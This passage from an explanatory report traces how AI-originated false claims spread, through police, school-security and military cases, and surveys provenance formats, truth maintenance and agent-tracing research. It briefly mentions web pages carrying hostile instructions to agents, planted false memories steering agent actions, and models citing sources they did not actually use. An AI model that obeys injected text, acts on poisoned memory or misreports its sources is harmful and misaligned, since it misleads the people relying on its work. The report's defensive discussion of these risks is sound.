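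Cooke also stated that his inspection examined how well the force worked, not the conduct of individual officers, for which police regulations provide their own safeguards. On the day he sent the letter, the Home Secretary told MPs that she had no confidence in the chief constable, according to Parallel Parliament's *West Midlands Police Debate* (2026), and Guildford soon lost his post. The police conduct watchdog is now investigating him and three other officers and staff for gross misconduct, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). The watchdog will have to consider separately who used Copilot without authorization, who failed to check its answer, and who knew about it when Parliament asked.

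The inspectorate's full report, published in September 2026, recommends that police chiefs introduce robust quality checks for intelligence prepared with AI. It also recommends that members of safety advisory groups declare when they have used AI and have a person verify the output. If someone had made such a declaration on 5 September, the silver commander would have known to look up the match, and Guildford would have had the right answer in December.

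### The cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County

A claim can also do harm after someone has checked it and found it false. On the evening of 20 October 2025, an AI system that searches camera footage for guns raised an alert about a 16-year-old student outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He was holding a crumpled bag of crisps. The school district's security staff reviewed the alert, saw that there was no gun and cancelled it.

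The principal had also received the alert but did not realize that security staff had cancelled it. She reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct for support. Officers arrived with their guns drawn, handcuffed the student, searched him and found no weapon.

The AI originated the claim, since nobody had reported a gun before the alert. The human reviewers reached the right conclusion before the police arrived, but they recorded it in the alert system, and people had already begun passing the claim to one another. Cancelling the alert could not by itself correct what the principal had told the officer or what the officer had told the precinct.

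Each step also made the claim harder to question. Someone who receives a camera alert knows there is a picture to check, but a call from a school police officer sounds like a report from someone who has reason to believe there is a gun. Unless the caller explains that the information came from software, the responding officers cannot know that the original evidence is an image they could ask to see. They may also count the principal and the school officer as two people who agree, although neither had any evidence beyond the alert.

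In Minab, the analyst's remarks reportedly failed to reach the targeting database in a similar way. But the strike's planners had years to find the correction, while the principal had only minutes and good reason not to wait if she believed a student was armed. If she had to verify every alert before calling for help, people could die when a gun is real. It would be safer to let her call at once and make sure that a cancellation reaches everyone who received the alert, with a named person responsible for telling the police.

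The district's superintendent and Omnilert, which supplies the system, said it had worked as intended because its purpose is to flag possible weapons for people to assess. That defence is reasonable for the detector, which will sometimes make mistakes, but less convincing for the whole arrangement of software, staff and police, which sent armed officers to a student after the district's own reviewers had cleared him. The defence also leaves the principal as the most visible person to blame, although a better design could have shown her the cancellation before she made the call.

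### The three cases compared

The entries for Minab depend largely on unnamed officials' descriptions of the unpublished review.

| | Minab | West Midlands Police | Baltimore County |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | The school compound was a military site | Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | A student had a gun |
| Originator | Whoever made the database record, which may have been true at the time | Microsoft Copilot | The AI gun detector |
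| Restaters | Staff who reused the record, and Maven | The intelligence manager and the silver commander | The principal and the school's police officer |
| Available check | Recent images, the school's website, the analyst's remarks | A list of past fixtures | The camera image, which reviewers did check |
| Who acted | US forces | The safety advisory group, which had decided before it received this claim | County police |
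| Who was blamed | Iran, US military staff, Palantir and the United States as a state | Mainly the chief constable | The system's defenders pointed to how people handled the alert |
| Missing record | A link from the analyst's remarks to the targeting database | A note in the police report that the match came from Copilot | A cancellation that reached everyone who had heard the claim |

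## Recording the origin of a claim and calculating what depends on it

If the police report had noted that the West Ham match came from Copilot, the note would have linked the sentence in the report to the search result it was based on. Software can store such links in a standard form and follow them back to the origin of a claim or forward to everything that depends on it.

### A PROV record for the valve claim

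PROV is the World Wide Web Consortium's family of provenance standards. According to Dublin Core, an organization that maintains metadata standards, it consists of twelve documents, published on 30 April 2013, and is meant to suit any field. The data model edited by Moreau and Missier has three basic types:

- An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a sentence or an idea.
- An *activity* happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities, as drafting a report does.
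- An *agent* is a person, organization or program that bears some responsibility for an entity, an activity or another agent's actions.

The record below describes the valve claim in PROV's notation, assuming the manager copied the sentence from the dashboard. The standard permits added labels, and `ex:text` is one invented for this example.

```
agent(engineer, [ prov:type='prov:Person' ])
agent(assistant, [ prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent' ])
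entity(remark, [ ex:text="I think the valve was replaced in May." ])
entity(report, [ ex:text="The valve was replaced in May." ])
entity(dashboard)
entity(email)
activity(drafting)

wasAttributedTo(remark, engineer)
used(drafting, remark)
wasGeneratedBy(report, drafting)
wasAssociatedWith(drafting, assistant)
wasDerivedFrom(report, remark)
wasDerivedFrom(dashboard, report, [ prov:type='prov:Quotation' ])
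wasDerivedFrom(email, dashboard, [ prov:type='prov:Quotation' ])
```

The line `wasDerivedFrom(report, remark)` means that the report's sentence came from the engineer's remark. A program that follows these links back from the email will pass through the dashboard and the report and reach a single origin, the remark, where it will find the engineer's name.

If the assistant had consulted a work order that the technician signed in May, the record could link the report to that work order with the type `PrimarySource`. PROV defines this as a relation between two things because a document can be a primary source for one purpose but not another. The work order would be a primary source for a report on when the technician replaced the valve, but not for one on the valve's condition in the autumn.

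The record has no standard place for the strength of a claim. A reader can see from the two texts that the assistant dropped "I think", but the link between them would look the same if the assistant had kept the phrase. The plant could add its own label, such as `ex:strength="hedged"`, but another company's software could not interpret it.

Endorsement is also missing. The plant could record that a supervisor carried out a "signing" activity that used the report, but this would not show whether the signature meant "I have checked this" or "I have received this." PROV's attribution does not help, because attributing a text to someone does not mean that they promise to defend its claims.

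PROV can also describe where the record itself came from, which helps readers decide how far to trust it. A *bundle* is a named set of provenance statements that can have its own author and date. If the assistant wrote the record above, a bundle could list it as the author, and an investigator might then want to compare the record with the plant's server logs.

### Claims, evidence and typed citations

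PROV can describe a painting or a car as easily as a sentence, but researchers who study scientific publishing have developed narrower formats for claims. A *nanopublication* contains a single assertion, such as "mosquitoes transmit malaria," written in a formal language, together with its provenance and some terms for searching and filtering. *Micropublications* (Clark, Ciccarese and Goble, 2014) criticizes this format mainly for leaving out the evidence. Its "Support" part holds descriptive details, such as the species or cell type, rather than data. The missing evidence matters little for the malaria claim, which scientists settled over a century ago, but it matters a great deal for a claim still in dispute.

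Clark and colleagues were promoting a rival format, so they had reason to stress the weaknesses of nanopublications. Their *micropublication* can hold a claim in ordinary language, including its hedges, and can be as small as one statement and the name of whoever made it. They define it as

MP = ⟨A, c, A_c, Φ, R⟩.

In the valve example, c is the claim that someone replaced the valve in May, and A_c attributes that claim to the engineer. A names whoever created the micropublication, who may be someone other than the engineer. Φ is the set of all items in the micropublication, including c, A_c and the qualifier "I think." R is the set of links by which one item supports or challenges another. Here R has one link, from A_c to c, which shows that the claim's only support is that the engineer made it. If a technician's work log turned up, R would gain a second link. If a contractor remembered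 the replacement happening in March, that statement could challenge the claim.

Micropublications also distinguish items they introduce from items they quote from other micropublications, which is close to the difference between originating and restating a claim. But they have no field for endorsement. A supervisor could publish a micropublication under their own name that argues for the valve claim, but readers would have to infer that the supervisor had agreed to take responsibility for it.

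Clark and colleagues designed micropublications partly in response to Greenberg's study of citation distortion. An ordinary citation points to a whole paper, so readers have to search it for the supporting passage. A micropublication can link the citing sentence directly to the sentence it relies on, so readers can compare the two. If such links had been normal practice, anyone tracing the claim that beta amyloid deposits come before muscle damage would have seen that the cited sentence was hedged with "may."

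The format exposed a weak citation in one of its own examples. A paper on Alzheimer's disease reported that the drug rapamycin could slow or block the disease in genetically engineered mice. It cited earlier work to show that such mice were a good model of the disease. Clark and colleagues looked for the matching claim in the cited paper and found that it concerned a line of mice called J6. The rapamycin experiment had used another line, J20, which the cited paper barely mentioned. The mismatch weakens a premise that the citation had seemed to support, though it doesn't refute the finding about rapamycin.

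Linking claims in this way helps most when an author has misdescribed a source. It helps less with citation bias, because authors who ignore contrary evidence can leave it out of a micropublication too. It also takes work, and Clark and colleagues note that an earlier attempt to have authors write formal summaries of their papers faltered because authors had little incentive. They suggest recording claims when researchers take notes on a paper, since the researchers have already found the relevant sentence by then.

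Labeling each citation with its purpose takes less work. *CiTO, the Citation Typing Ontology* (Shotton, 2010) provides 23 relationships for this. Ten are factual, such as `usesDataFrom` and `sharesAuthorsWith`, and thirteen are rhetorical, such as `confirms`, `qualifies` and `disagreesWith`. With `sharesAuthorsWith` labels, readers of the muscle disease literature might have noticed that supposedly separate studies came from one laboratory.

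The other labels mostly record what the citing author intended. An author who misread a paper that found almost no beta amyloid would sincerely choose `obtainsSupportFrom`, and the label would make the mistake look more authoritative. CiTO also links whole documents, so it cannot identify the sentence at fault. However, Shotton points out that building a network like Greenberg's would become trivially easy if publishers released citation data freely in this form.

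### Why a result exists and where its words came from

A PROV record can list several sources for one text without showing whether all of them were necessary or any one would have been enough. The difference matters when a source turns out to be wrong. To explain query results, database researchers developed a precise way to express this difference.

In *Why and Where* (2001), Buneman, Khanna and Tan separated two meanings of the question "Where did this come from?" *Why-provenance* is the source data that influenced the existence of a result, and *where-provenance* is the places from which software extracted it. In their slides for a talk, *Data Provenance* (2001), the same researchers warned that databases typically lose both kinds when people copy or transform them.

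Suppose the plant's scheduling software cancels the inspection and displays "Replaced in May: no inspection needed." It has three items to draw on:

- *e*, the engineer's remark that the valve was replaced in May;
- *l*, a technician's work log that also gives May;
- *p*, a rule that a valve replaced this year needs no inspection this year.

*Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) calls a set of records a *witness* if it is sufficient to produce the result. The cancellation has two minimal witnesses, {e, p} and {l, p}. The set {e, l, p} is also a witness but not a minimal one, because removing e alone or l alone still leaves a witness. The why-provenance of the cancellation is therefore {{e, p}, {l, p}}.

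The where-provenance of the word "May" is the month field in e, in l or in both. The rule is part of every witness, but the software did not copy the month from it, so someone who traced only the word "May" would find the engineer and the technician but might never ask whether the rule was sensible.

Where-provenance can also depend on trivial details of how a query is written. Cheney and colleagues give an example with two tables, one of travel agencies and one of tours, that both contain the agency name "HarborCruz." Two queries produce identical lists of agencies that offer boat tours, but one copies the name from the first table and the other copies it from the second. Similarly, whether the plant's dashboard credits "May" to the engineer or the technician could depend on which table the programmer used. Equivalent queries always have the same minimal witnesses, so minimal witnesses are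 a safer guide to what a decision depends on.

### Adding and multiplying sources

*Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) replaced these sets with algebraic expressions in which each source is a letter. The sum x + y means that either source would be enough to support the result, and the product x·y means that the result needs both.

*Semiring Provenance for Lightweight Description Logics* (2023) builds the expression for a result by multiplying the labels of the facts in each combination that produces it, then adding the products. *Revisiting Semiring Provenance for Datalog* (2022) states the two readings as formal properties that a definition of provenance can have or lack.

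A *commutative semiring* is any set of values whose addition and multiplication follow most of the rules of school arithmetic. The order of terms does not matter, and x·(y + z) = x·y + x·z. Adding 0 or multiplying by 1 changes nothing, and multiplying by 0 gives 0. Subtraction and division are not required. In *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen, 2011), 0 stands for absent data and 1 for data that is always available.

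The engineer's remark is e. The report's sentence came only from the remark, the dashboard's only from the report, and the email's only from the dashboard:

report = e, dashboard = e, email = e.

If each of these three texts counts as a way to support the claim, the total is

e + e + e = 3e.

The 3 counts the different ways of deriving the claim. To count origins instead, one adds the rule x + x = x, which holds for the logical "or." Then e + e + e = e, and the claim has one origin. A manager who treats the report and the dashboard as separate evidence is in effect giving each copy its own letter, as if each had a different origin.

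The same rule exposes a weakness in the common safeguard of requiring two records to agree. Suppose the plant requires this before anyone cancels an inspection, and the report and the dashboard both give May. The decision uses both records, so its expression is e·e, or e². If repeats don't count in multiplication either, e² = e, which means a single remark has satisfied a safeguard meant to require two sources.

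With the work log, the claim about May has the expression e + l. To see what happens if the engineer withdraws the remark, one sets e to 0:

0 + l = l.

The claim survives on the strength of the log. The cancelled inspection also needed the rule, so its expression is

(e + l)·p = e·p + l·p,

and the two products are the two minimal witnesses. Setting e to 0 leaves l·p, so the decision still has support. Setting p to 0 leaves nothing, however many people remember May.

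If the plant had required both the remark and the log, the expression would have been e·l·p, and losing either would have left the decision unsupported. A plain list of sources ("engineer, log, rule") would be the same in both cases. Green and colleagues make this point with two query results that draw on the same two records. Each result can be derived from a different one of the records alone, so distrusting one record affects the two results differently.

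The algebra also works for a sentence with more than one originator. If the report gives the date as "12 May" and the assistant invented the day, the full date depends on e·a, where *a* is the invented day. Setting *a* to 0 removes the support for "12 May," but the engineer's remark still supports "May."

### Putting values into the expression

Green and colleagues proved that software can work out the expression once, insert values later, and get the same answer as if it had rerun the whole query with those values. This holds if the query only selects, combines and merges records. Software can therefore use one stored expression to answer several questions, depending on what addition and multiplication stand for.

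The table does this for (e + l)·p, on the assumption that the remark and the rule are public and the log is confidential. The last row uses invented strengths of 0.4 for the remark, 0.9 for the log and 0.8 for the rule.

| Question about the decision | + | · | All sources | Without e | Without l |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it have support? | Or | And | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How many derivations does it have? | Add | Multiply | 2 | 1 | 1 |
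| What clearance does a reader need to see one complete justification? | Lower level | Higher level | Public | Confidential | Public |
| How strong is its best justification, judged by the weakest part? | Larger | Smaller | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The method in the last row is useful for tracking claims because repeating a claim adds no strength. Three copies of the engineer's remark have a combined strength of 0.4, the same as one copy. But two independent witnesses with a strength of 0.4 each also have a combined strength of only 0.4, although their agreement should count for something.

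Probabilities can reflect that agreement only if the program first reduces e + e + e to e. Otherwise it would count one remark as three independent chances of being right.

ProvSQL, an extension for the PostgreSQL database, can attach either the witnesses or the full expression to each result of a query, according to its documentation on PGXN, a directory of PostgreSQL extensions.

Totals need a different treatment. Suppose the dashboard also states that the plant has replaced three valves this year, based on the engineer's remark and on two other records, b and c. If the remark is wrong, the total should fall to two, not disappear. Storing a separate total for every combination of records that might prove wrong is impractical, since n records have 2ⁿ combinations. Amsterdamer and colleagues instead attach each number to its source and leave the sum unfinished:

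e⊗1 + b⊗1 + c⊗1.

The symbol ⊗ ties a number to its source, so e⊗1 is the number 1 from source e. Setting e to 0 and the others to 1 gives a total of 2. Such sums are incompatible with the rule that ignores repeats, e + e = e. Under that rule, e⊗1 must equal e⊗1 + e⊗1, and setting e to 1 gives 1 = 2, which is false. A program that ignores repeats can still find the largest or smallest value, such as the date of the latest replacement.

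### Sources that rely on each other

Citations and AI-written reports can form loops. Suppose the assistant writes each handover report from the engineer's remark and the dashboard, while the dashboard copies the report. Call the report *r* and the dashboard *d*, and treat the assistant's two sources as alternatives:

r = e + d, d = r.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives r = e + r, so each trip around the loop adds another e. Green and colleagues solve such equations by starting with every unknown at 0 and applying the equations repeatedly. Here, the number of derivations grows without limit. If repeats don't count, r settles at e, so the loop adds nothing to the engineer's remark.

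If the engineer never made the remark, e is 0, and r and d both start at 0 and stay there. Two documents that cite only each other have no support, however often they do so. A reader following the links by hand might go around the loop once, see that each document had a source, and stop checking.

### Withdrawing a belief when its assumptions fail

Two decades before provenance semirings, AI researchers built *truth maintenance systems* to track which statements in a reasoning program were justified. The program sends the system each conclusion it draws, along with the statements it used. In *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986), the system labels every statement with the sets of assumptions from which it can be derived.

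Let E, L and P be the assumptions that the engineer's remark, the work log and the inspection rule are correct. The statement "this valve needs no inspection" then has the label

{E, P}, {L, P}.

These sets match the minimal witnesses and the products in e·p + l·p. De Kleer requires a label to meet four conditions. No set in the label may contain a known contradiction, and the statement must follow from each set. Any other consistent set from which the statement follows must include a listed set, and no listed set may include another.

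When a set of assumptions leads to a contradiction, the system records the set as a *nogood* and removes every set that contains it from every label. If the engineer admits confusing two valves, {E} becomes a nogood and the label shrinks to {L, P}. If the log also turns out to be about another valve, the label becomes empty, and the system no longer treats the statement as believed. The statement stays in the database because a new record could support it again.

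De Kleer warns against confusing a lack of belief with belief in the opposite. Once neither the remark nor the log can be relied on, the manager has no reason to think that the valve is new, but also no evidence that it is old. A dashboard that changed "Replaced in May" to "Not replaced" would be originating a new claim. The accurate entry would be "Replacement date unknown".

Truth maintenance also handles disagreement, which the algebra above does not. Suppose the contractor says there was only one replacement, in March. Call the assumption that the contractor is right C. Since E and C cannot both hold, {E, C} is a nogood. Earlier truth maintenance systems kept a single consistent set of beliefs at a time, so they would have to choose between May and March. De Kleer's system keeps both assumptions and rejects only conclusions that rely on the two together.

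In this case, keeping both dates shows that the disagreement does not affect the decision. Without the log, the decision to skip the inspection has the label {E, P}, {C, P}, because March and May both fall within the year. The manager can act without finding out whose memory is better, although both could still be wrong. If the rule covered only the past six months and it was now October, March would be too early, so {C, P} would drop out of the label and the manager would need to find out.

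The drawback is that n assumptions can form 2ⁿ sets, so thirty remarks allow more than a billion. Labels save space by listing only the smallest sets. De Kleer built the system for programs that compare many possible solutions to a problem. A plant that only needs to know which reports rely on one withdrawn remark could use a simpler method.

### What the calculation cannot establish

An expression records where a claim came from, not whether it is true, so it would still be e + l if the engineer and the technician had both written about the wrong valve. De Kleer's system treats each statement as a symbol with no internal meaning. It cannot detect that "the valve was replaced in May" conflicts with "the valve is twelve years old," so something else has to report the contradiction to it.

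This affects how the plant should make corrections. If the engineer withdraws the remark, setting e to 0 is right. But if a technician opens the housing and finds an old valve, setting e to 0 is not enough, because l would still support a claim the technician has just refuted. Someone has to record that the observation contradicts both the log and the remark.

The result also depends on whether the record is complete. If the technician filled in the log after asking the engineer, e + l is really e + e, or just e, but software with no record of that conversation would count two origins.

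A database program can build these expressions because a query specifies exactly how to combine records. This is harder with a language model, which produces a sentence from everything in its prompt and from its training, and does not record which of these inputs affected the result.

Moreau and Missier point out that, in the PROV standard, an activity can use something without the result deriving from it, as when an artist mixes a paint that never reaches the canvas. The standard does not specify how to tell whether a derivation occurred. The plant's software can log that the assistant had the engineer's remark in its prompt, which justifies recording `used(drafting, remark)`, but `wasDerivedFrom(report, remark)` is an inference.

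In the valve case, the inference is safe if the remark was the only text that mentioned May. It is less safe if the prompt also contained the work log and last month's report, *m*. The software could treat all three as necessary, e·l·m, but then an unrelated correction to last month's report would remove the claim's support. If it treated any one of them as enough, e + l + m, the claim would still count as supported after the loss of both the remark and the log, even if last month's report never mentioned the valve.

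The plant can run the assistant again without the remark, which in practice sets e to 0. This is a better test than asking the assistant where it got the sentence, because the answer would be another sentence of uncertain origin. If "May" still appears, the assistant did not need the remark, at least on that run. The plant would have to repeat the test several times because a model's output can vary. It would also need to test removing the log to find out whether either text was enough.

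## Putting claim tracking into working systems

To track claims, a plant would need a format for the records and software that notes who made each claim, keeps that note attached when the assistant rewrites the claim, checks the evidence, shows the manager the claim's origin, and warns the manager if the claim proves false. A failure at any of these stages can make the others ineffective.

In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 works about tracing what AI agents do. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as databases and search engines. Most of the systems they compared did one or two parts of tracing well, and none of the benchmarks they catalogued tested the whole tracing process. They found the works by following citations from fifteen starting papers, so they may have missed some systems.

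### Capturing the originator

The assistant should save the engineer's exact words and name, along with the time, before it drafts anything, because a qualifier such as "I think" can't be restored later if it wasn't saved. It could also ask whether the engineer saw the new valve or only heard about it.

Software for joint work between people and AI often does not record who contributed what. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) examined 198 papers on systems that help people write, code or design with AI. In these systems, the user and the AI commonly worked out together what the user wanted the system to bring about (the *intent*), but the software seldom recorded which of them had contributed each part of it. One exception is CoExploreDS, a design tool that marks who authored each part.

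Almost none of the systems distinguished a tentative wish from a firm decision either. Although an intent such as "inspect the valves in June" is not a claim, since it cannot be true or false, software that treats "maybe June" as "June" loses the uncertainty in the same way as an assistant that drops "I think."

### Carrying the label through rewriting and tool calls

Rewriting tends to remove hedges and sources, so storing them outside the text is safer. The plant could give the engineer's remark an identifier and link the report's sentence to it. A reader could then find the original wording even if the assistant had changed it.

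Something still has to decide which sentence gets which link, and Wang and colleagues distinguish three ways of doing so:

- The software logs an event as it happens, such as the assistant receiving the engineer's remark. They call this link *instrumented*.
- A person or another model later judges that the sentence depended on the remark, which makes the link *inferred*.
- The assistant itself names the remark as its source, which makes the link *declared*.

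Declared links, including explanations in a model's written reasoning, are the weakest because a model can cite a passage it did not use or act on a stored memory it never mentions.

More detailed logs would still not show whether the assistant needed the remark. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend keeping ordinary step-by-step logs and spending the rest of the budget on making the agent rerunnable and having people judge whether evidence supports a claim.

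The sources of values used in tool calls also need tracking. A log may show that an agent read a web page and then sent an email, but not whether the recipient's address came from the user or from the page, which might contain hostile instructions. Among security systems, Agent-Sentry tracks the sources of values that an agent passes to sensitive tools, and Fides labels information by confidentiality and trustworthiness and enforces those labels while the agent runs. A similar system at the plant could stop the scheduling tool from cancelling an inspection based on an unverified remark, without having to determine whether the remark was true.

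### When a tool makes a claim look like an observation

A tool call can also make a claim look better supported than it is. Suppose the assistant passes the engineer's remark to a second language model that the plant has set up as a "maintenance expert." The model replies, "Valve replaced in May; no inspection needed." Because this reply is a tool result, the software files it with sensor readings and database queries, and the assistant treats it as an observation even though nobody has observed the valve.

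In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, Romanchuk and Bondar argue that a step strengthens the case for a claim only if it adds a new observation or a validated rule of inference, such as a mathematical derivation. Passing through a tool does neither. They also offer a proof that circular justification is unavoidable in a system with three properties:

1. The system treats statements from the agent and from its tools as interchangeable.
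2. It accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever kind of tool produced it.
3. Statements generated by a model can influence how firmly the system asserts a claim.

In such a system, one model can make a claim, a second can agree with it through a tool, and the system can count that agreement as an observation. Using a better second model does not help, because it hasn't looked at the valve either. The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, so its importance depends on how many real systems satisfy them. Romanchuk and Bondar believe that common agent frameworks do, but they illustrate this with sample code and did not test any frameworks.

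The proposed remedy is to label each tool as one of three types. An *observer*, such as a sensor or a database query, reports the state of the world. A *computation*, such as sorting, transforms existing observations. A *generator*, such as a language model, produces new statements, which the system must never accept as observations.

A developer could add these labels quickly, and they would catch the "maintenance expert" but not the dashboard. A database query counts as an observer, yet a query to the dashboard's database returns the sentence the assistant wrote, which may not match the state of the valve. The targeting database in the Minab case would have had the same problem, because it accurately returned an outdated record. The plant would therefore have to label each record as well as each tool, so that a generated sentence kept its label wherever the software stored it. The result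 of a computation should also carry its inputs' labels, so that the average of three guesses is labeled as a guess.

The rule is arguably too strict for generators. If a model transcribes the date from a photograph of a work order, the transcription is useful evidence even though it may contain mistakes. The system could keep the photograph as the observation and link the transcription to it. A second model's agreement can also be some evidence for a claim, if that model would probably have contradicted the claim had it been false. The label "generated" is best treated as a reason to find out what the statement was based on.

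### Checking whether the evidence supports the claim

A link can survive every rewrite and still lead to the wrong evidence. For example, a handover report might cite a work order for the sentence "The valve was replaced in May" when the order was for painting the valve. Wang and colleagues distinguish between whether a claim has a citation and whether the evidence supports it. Readers can't determine the second from a record that stores only citations. Wang and colleagues also distinguish support from influence. A false entry in an agent's memory, for example, can cause an action without justifying it.

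That difference affects how developers should test their systems. If an attacker plants a few false memories that matter only for certain questions, a defence can block all of them and barely change the agent's average accuracy, so developers would have to measure separately whether the defence stopped the false memories from influencing actions.

In the survey, the tools that check whether claims are supported mostly compare final answers with retrieved documents, and the tools that track an agent's tool calls often don't check support. An agent that cancels inspections needs to have its tool calls tracked and its claims checked.

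Even a careful check can test a slightly different claim from the one its author meant. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) gives the example of a statement that the maximum of f(x) = x·e^(−x), for x ≥ 0, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so the statement is false if 0.37 is exact and true if it is rounded. The paper's software detected the ambiguity and tested both readings. Two of its three mathematical tools disproved the exact version and proved the rounded one, while the third was inconclusive. A program that tested only the rounded version would have reported success to an author who meant the exact one.

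At the plant, software asked to verify that the valve was replaced in May might check only that someone opened a work order for it in May. Eigner and colleagues try to expose such substitutions by fixing the list of claims before any tool runs and translating each check back into an ordinary sentence. A person who reads "Someone opened a work order in May" can see that it differs from the original claim and decide whether it is good enough. In their current version, one AI writes the checks for every tool and also translates them back, so it could make the same mistake throughout. They have demonstrated the method on two short claims.

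### Showing the origin to the decision-maker

The manager needed to see the origin next to the claim, so a log that only investigators read would not have helped. Intelligence services have long had to summarize a source in a small space. The *Admiralty code*, which NATO militaries use in various forms, rates the source with a letter and the information with a number.

| Source | Information |
|---|---|
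| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

A remark from an engineer who is usually right might be rated B3. A remark from the same engineer that contradicted all the other evidence might be rated B5. The source and the claim are rated separately so that readers can allow for a good source being wrong or a poor one being right.

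Analysts who use the code still need to trace claims. A rating of 1 requires independent confirmation, and an analyst who overlooked the copying might count the dashboard as confirmation and raise the valve claim from B3 to B1. The assistant also needs its own rating, because it might relay a reliable engineer's words inaccurately. An untested assistant would start at F.

US intelligence rules rely more on describing sources. Intelligence Community Directive 206 requires analysts to cite the sources behind their finished reports and covers how to describe them. Directive 203 lists factors that can affect a source's credibility, including its access to the information, its motives and the age of its information. Analysts must also distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgments. They must not state their confidence in a judgment in the same sentence as the likelihood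 of an event, because readers could confuse the two.

The manager would learn more from "shift engineer, from memory, not checked" than from "B3," but might still overlook it. A short hint helped people in the estimation experiments described earlier, so the scheduling software could display the question "Who has seen the new valve?" before it cancels an inspection.

### Passing on corrections

If the engineer withdraws the remark, the software can follow the links forward from it and flag the report, the dashboard and the cancelled inspection. It should mark the old sentence as unreliable but not delete it, because an investigator may later need to know what the manager saw.

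The links stop at the edge of the system, as they did for the gun alert in Baltimore County. If a manager mentioned the valve in a phone call, the software cannot trace that copy of the claim. The plant would therefore have to notify everyone who had opened the report and ask them to tell anyone they had informed. A correction is also a claim, so it needs an originator. Otherwise, an anonymous user could easily sabotage the record by withdrawing the engineer's remark.

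Someone could also alter the log after an accident. None of the system descriptions that Wang and colleagues reviewed showed that the system protected its traces from later changes or made such changes detectable. This matters most when the organization that keeps the log may be at fault, as the plant might be if the old valve failed.

### AI-assisted police reports in California

Police reports show how hard it is to introduce even simple records. Draft One, made by the police technology company Axon, drafts reports from the audio of officers' body cameras. EFF, a US digital rights group that opposes AI-written police reports, investigated the product and reported in July 2025 that it stored neither its first draft nor any later version. An officer edited the draft, signed an acknowledgement and pasted the text into the department's own system. The draft disappeared when the officer closed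 the window. The audit logs showed that an officer had requested a draft, but not who had written which sentence.

Axon did this deliberately. One of its product managers said the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for police departments and prosecutors. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2025) gives the more neutral reason that keeping the draft in the browser prevents departments' reports from being stored outside their own records system.

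California's SB 524 became law on 10 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB524* (2025). The text in AGORA's *California SB 524*, part of a collection of AI laws, requires police agencies to have a policy on disclosure and signatures, and to keep certain records:

- **Disclosure:** The report must name every AI program used and state that it "was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence."
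- **Signature:** The officer who prepared the report must verify that they reviewed it and that its facts are true and correct.
- **First draft:** The agency must keep the first AI-written draft for as long as it keeps the official report. Such a draft does not count as the officer's statement.
- **Audit trail:** For the same period, the agency must keep a record of who used the AI and which video and audio footage, if any, went into the report.

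EFF pointed out that unless Axon changed Draft One, agencies would have to save the drafts themselves or stop using the product. Axon appears to have changed it. The *Draft One User Guide* (2026), dated 13 March, lists an "Original AI-generated draft retention report" in its contents. The 2025 edition did not list this report.

Comparing the saved draft with the final report reveals what changed, but it can mislead someone trying to find out who originated a claim. Officers can speak or type extra details for Draft One to work into its draft, and according to the 2026 guide, the software does not store these words. Its audit trail shows only that the officer added details. Suppose an officer types "he reached for his waistband" and Draft One includes it. The sentence will appear in the saved draft, so a defence lawyer may conclude that the AI invented it, and the officer could encourage that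 conclusion. An officer can even create a draft from narration alone, without selecting any footage.

A second gap concerns later drafts. Before accepting a draft, the officer can ask for a longer or shorter one or add more details. The law requires the agency to keep only the initial version, so the AI may have made some of the changes between that version and the final report. The required audit trail would not show who made each change. California Legislature's *SB 524* (2025), an analysis prepared for lawmakers, notes that amendments narrowed the audit trail requirements before the final vote.

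Besides warning readers, the disclosure helps agencies find AI-assisted reports. When EFF requested such reports from the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office, which already required a disclosure, staff searched for "draft one" and found more than 3,000 from about four months. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, could not produce such a list. If a software fault had affected reports in both places, Palm Beach County could have found the ones to review much more easily.

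The signature is harder to enforce. Departments can configure Draft One to insert absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of highly trained squirrels, and to block the report until the officer removes them. Removing them shows that the officer looked at the text, but not that they compared it with what happened, since anyone could spot the error. A subtle mistake, such as a wrong street name, would be a better test, but if the officer missed it, the department would have put a false statement in a police report.

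### Reports on whole conversations

Someone with a complete transcript may want a summary of who did what. CoTrace, described earlier, divides credit for each requirement of a task. Two other methods take nearly opposite approaches to scoring.

In *LLMography*, Bousmah (2026) proposes a report on a human-AI conversation, analogous to a bibliography. A language model reads the transcript, scores it out of 100 on qualities such as human direction and traceability, and assigns a label from A (minimal AI assistance) to E (insufficient traceability). Bousmah applied the method to conversations from 19 volunteer engineering students. The average score for human direction was 86.8, and 14 conversations received a C ("human–AI co-produced").

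Such scores could help a teacher choose which conversations to read, but they provide little information about any one claim. A well-directed conversation with a high score could still contain the altered sentence about the valve. A model also produces the score from a transcript, so under Romanchuk and Bondar's scheme the score would come from a generator. Someone who relied on it as a measurement would be making the mistake they describe.

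Eigner and colleagues propose a dialog report that gives no overall figure for the AI's share. They argue that an important correction, thousands of lines of code and an author's final approval have no common unit. The report instead lists the turns in which the person or the AI corrected the other in a way that changed the work. For each of these turns, it quotes the decisive words and describes what both parties contributed. When it is unclear whether a turn counts as a correction, the report gives the totals with and without it.

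This is closer to what an investigator needs, because a reader can check a quotation against the transcript. It would still miss the valve claim if nobody corrected it, because the report focuses on changes of direction and the assistant accepted the engineer's remark without comment. Eigner and colleagues did not produce a dialog report for their mathematical example, so its usefulness is untested there.

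### What a log cannot show

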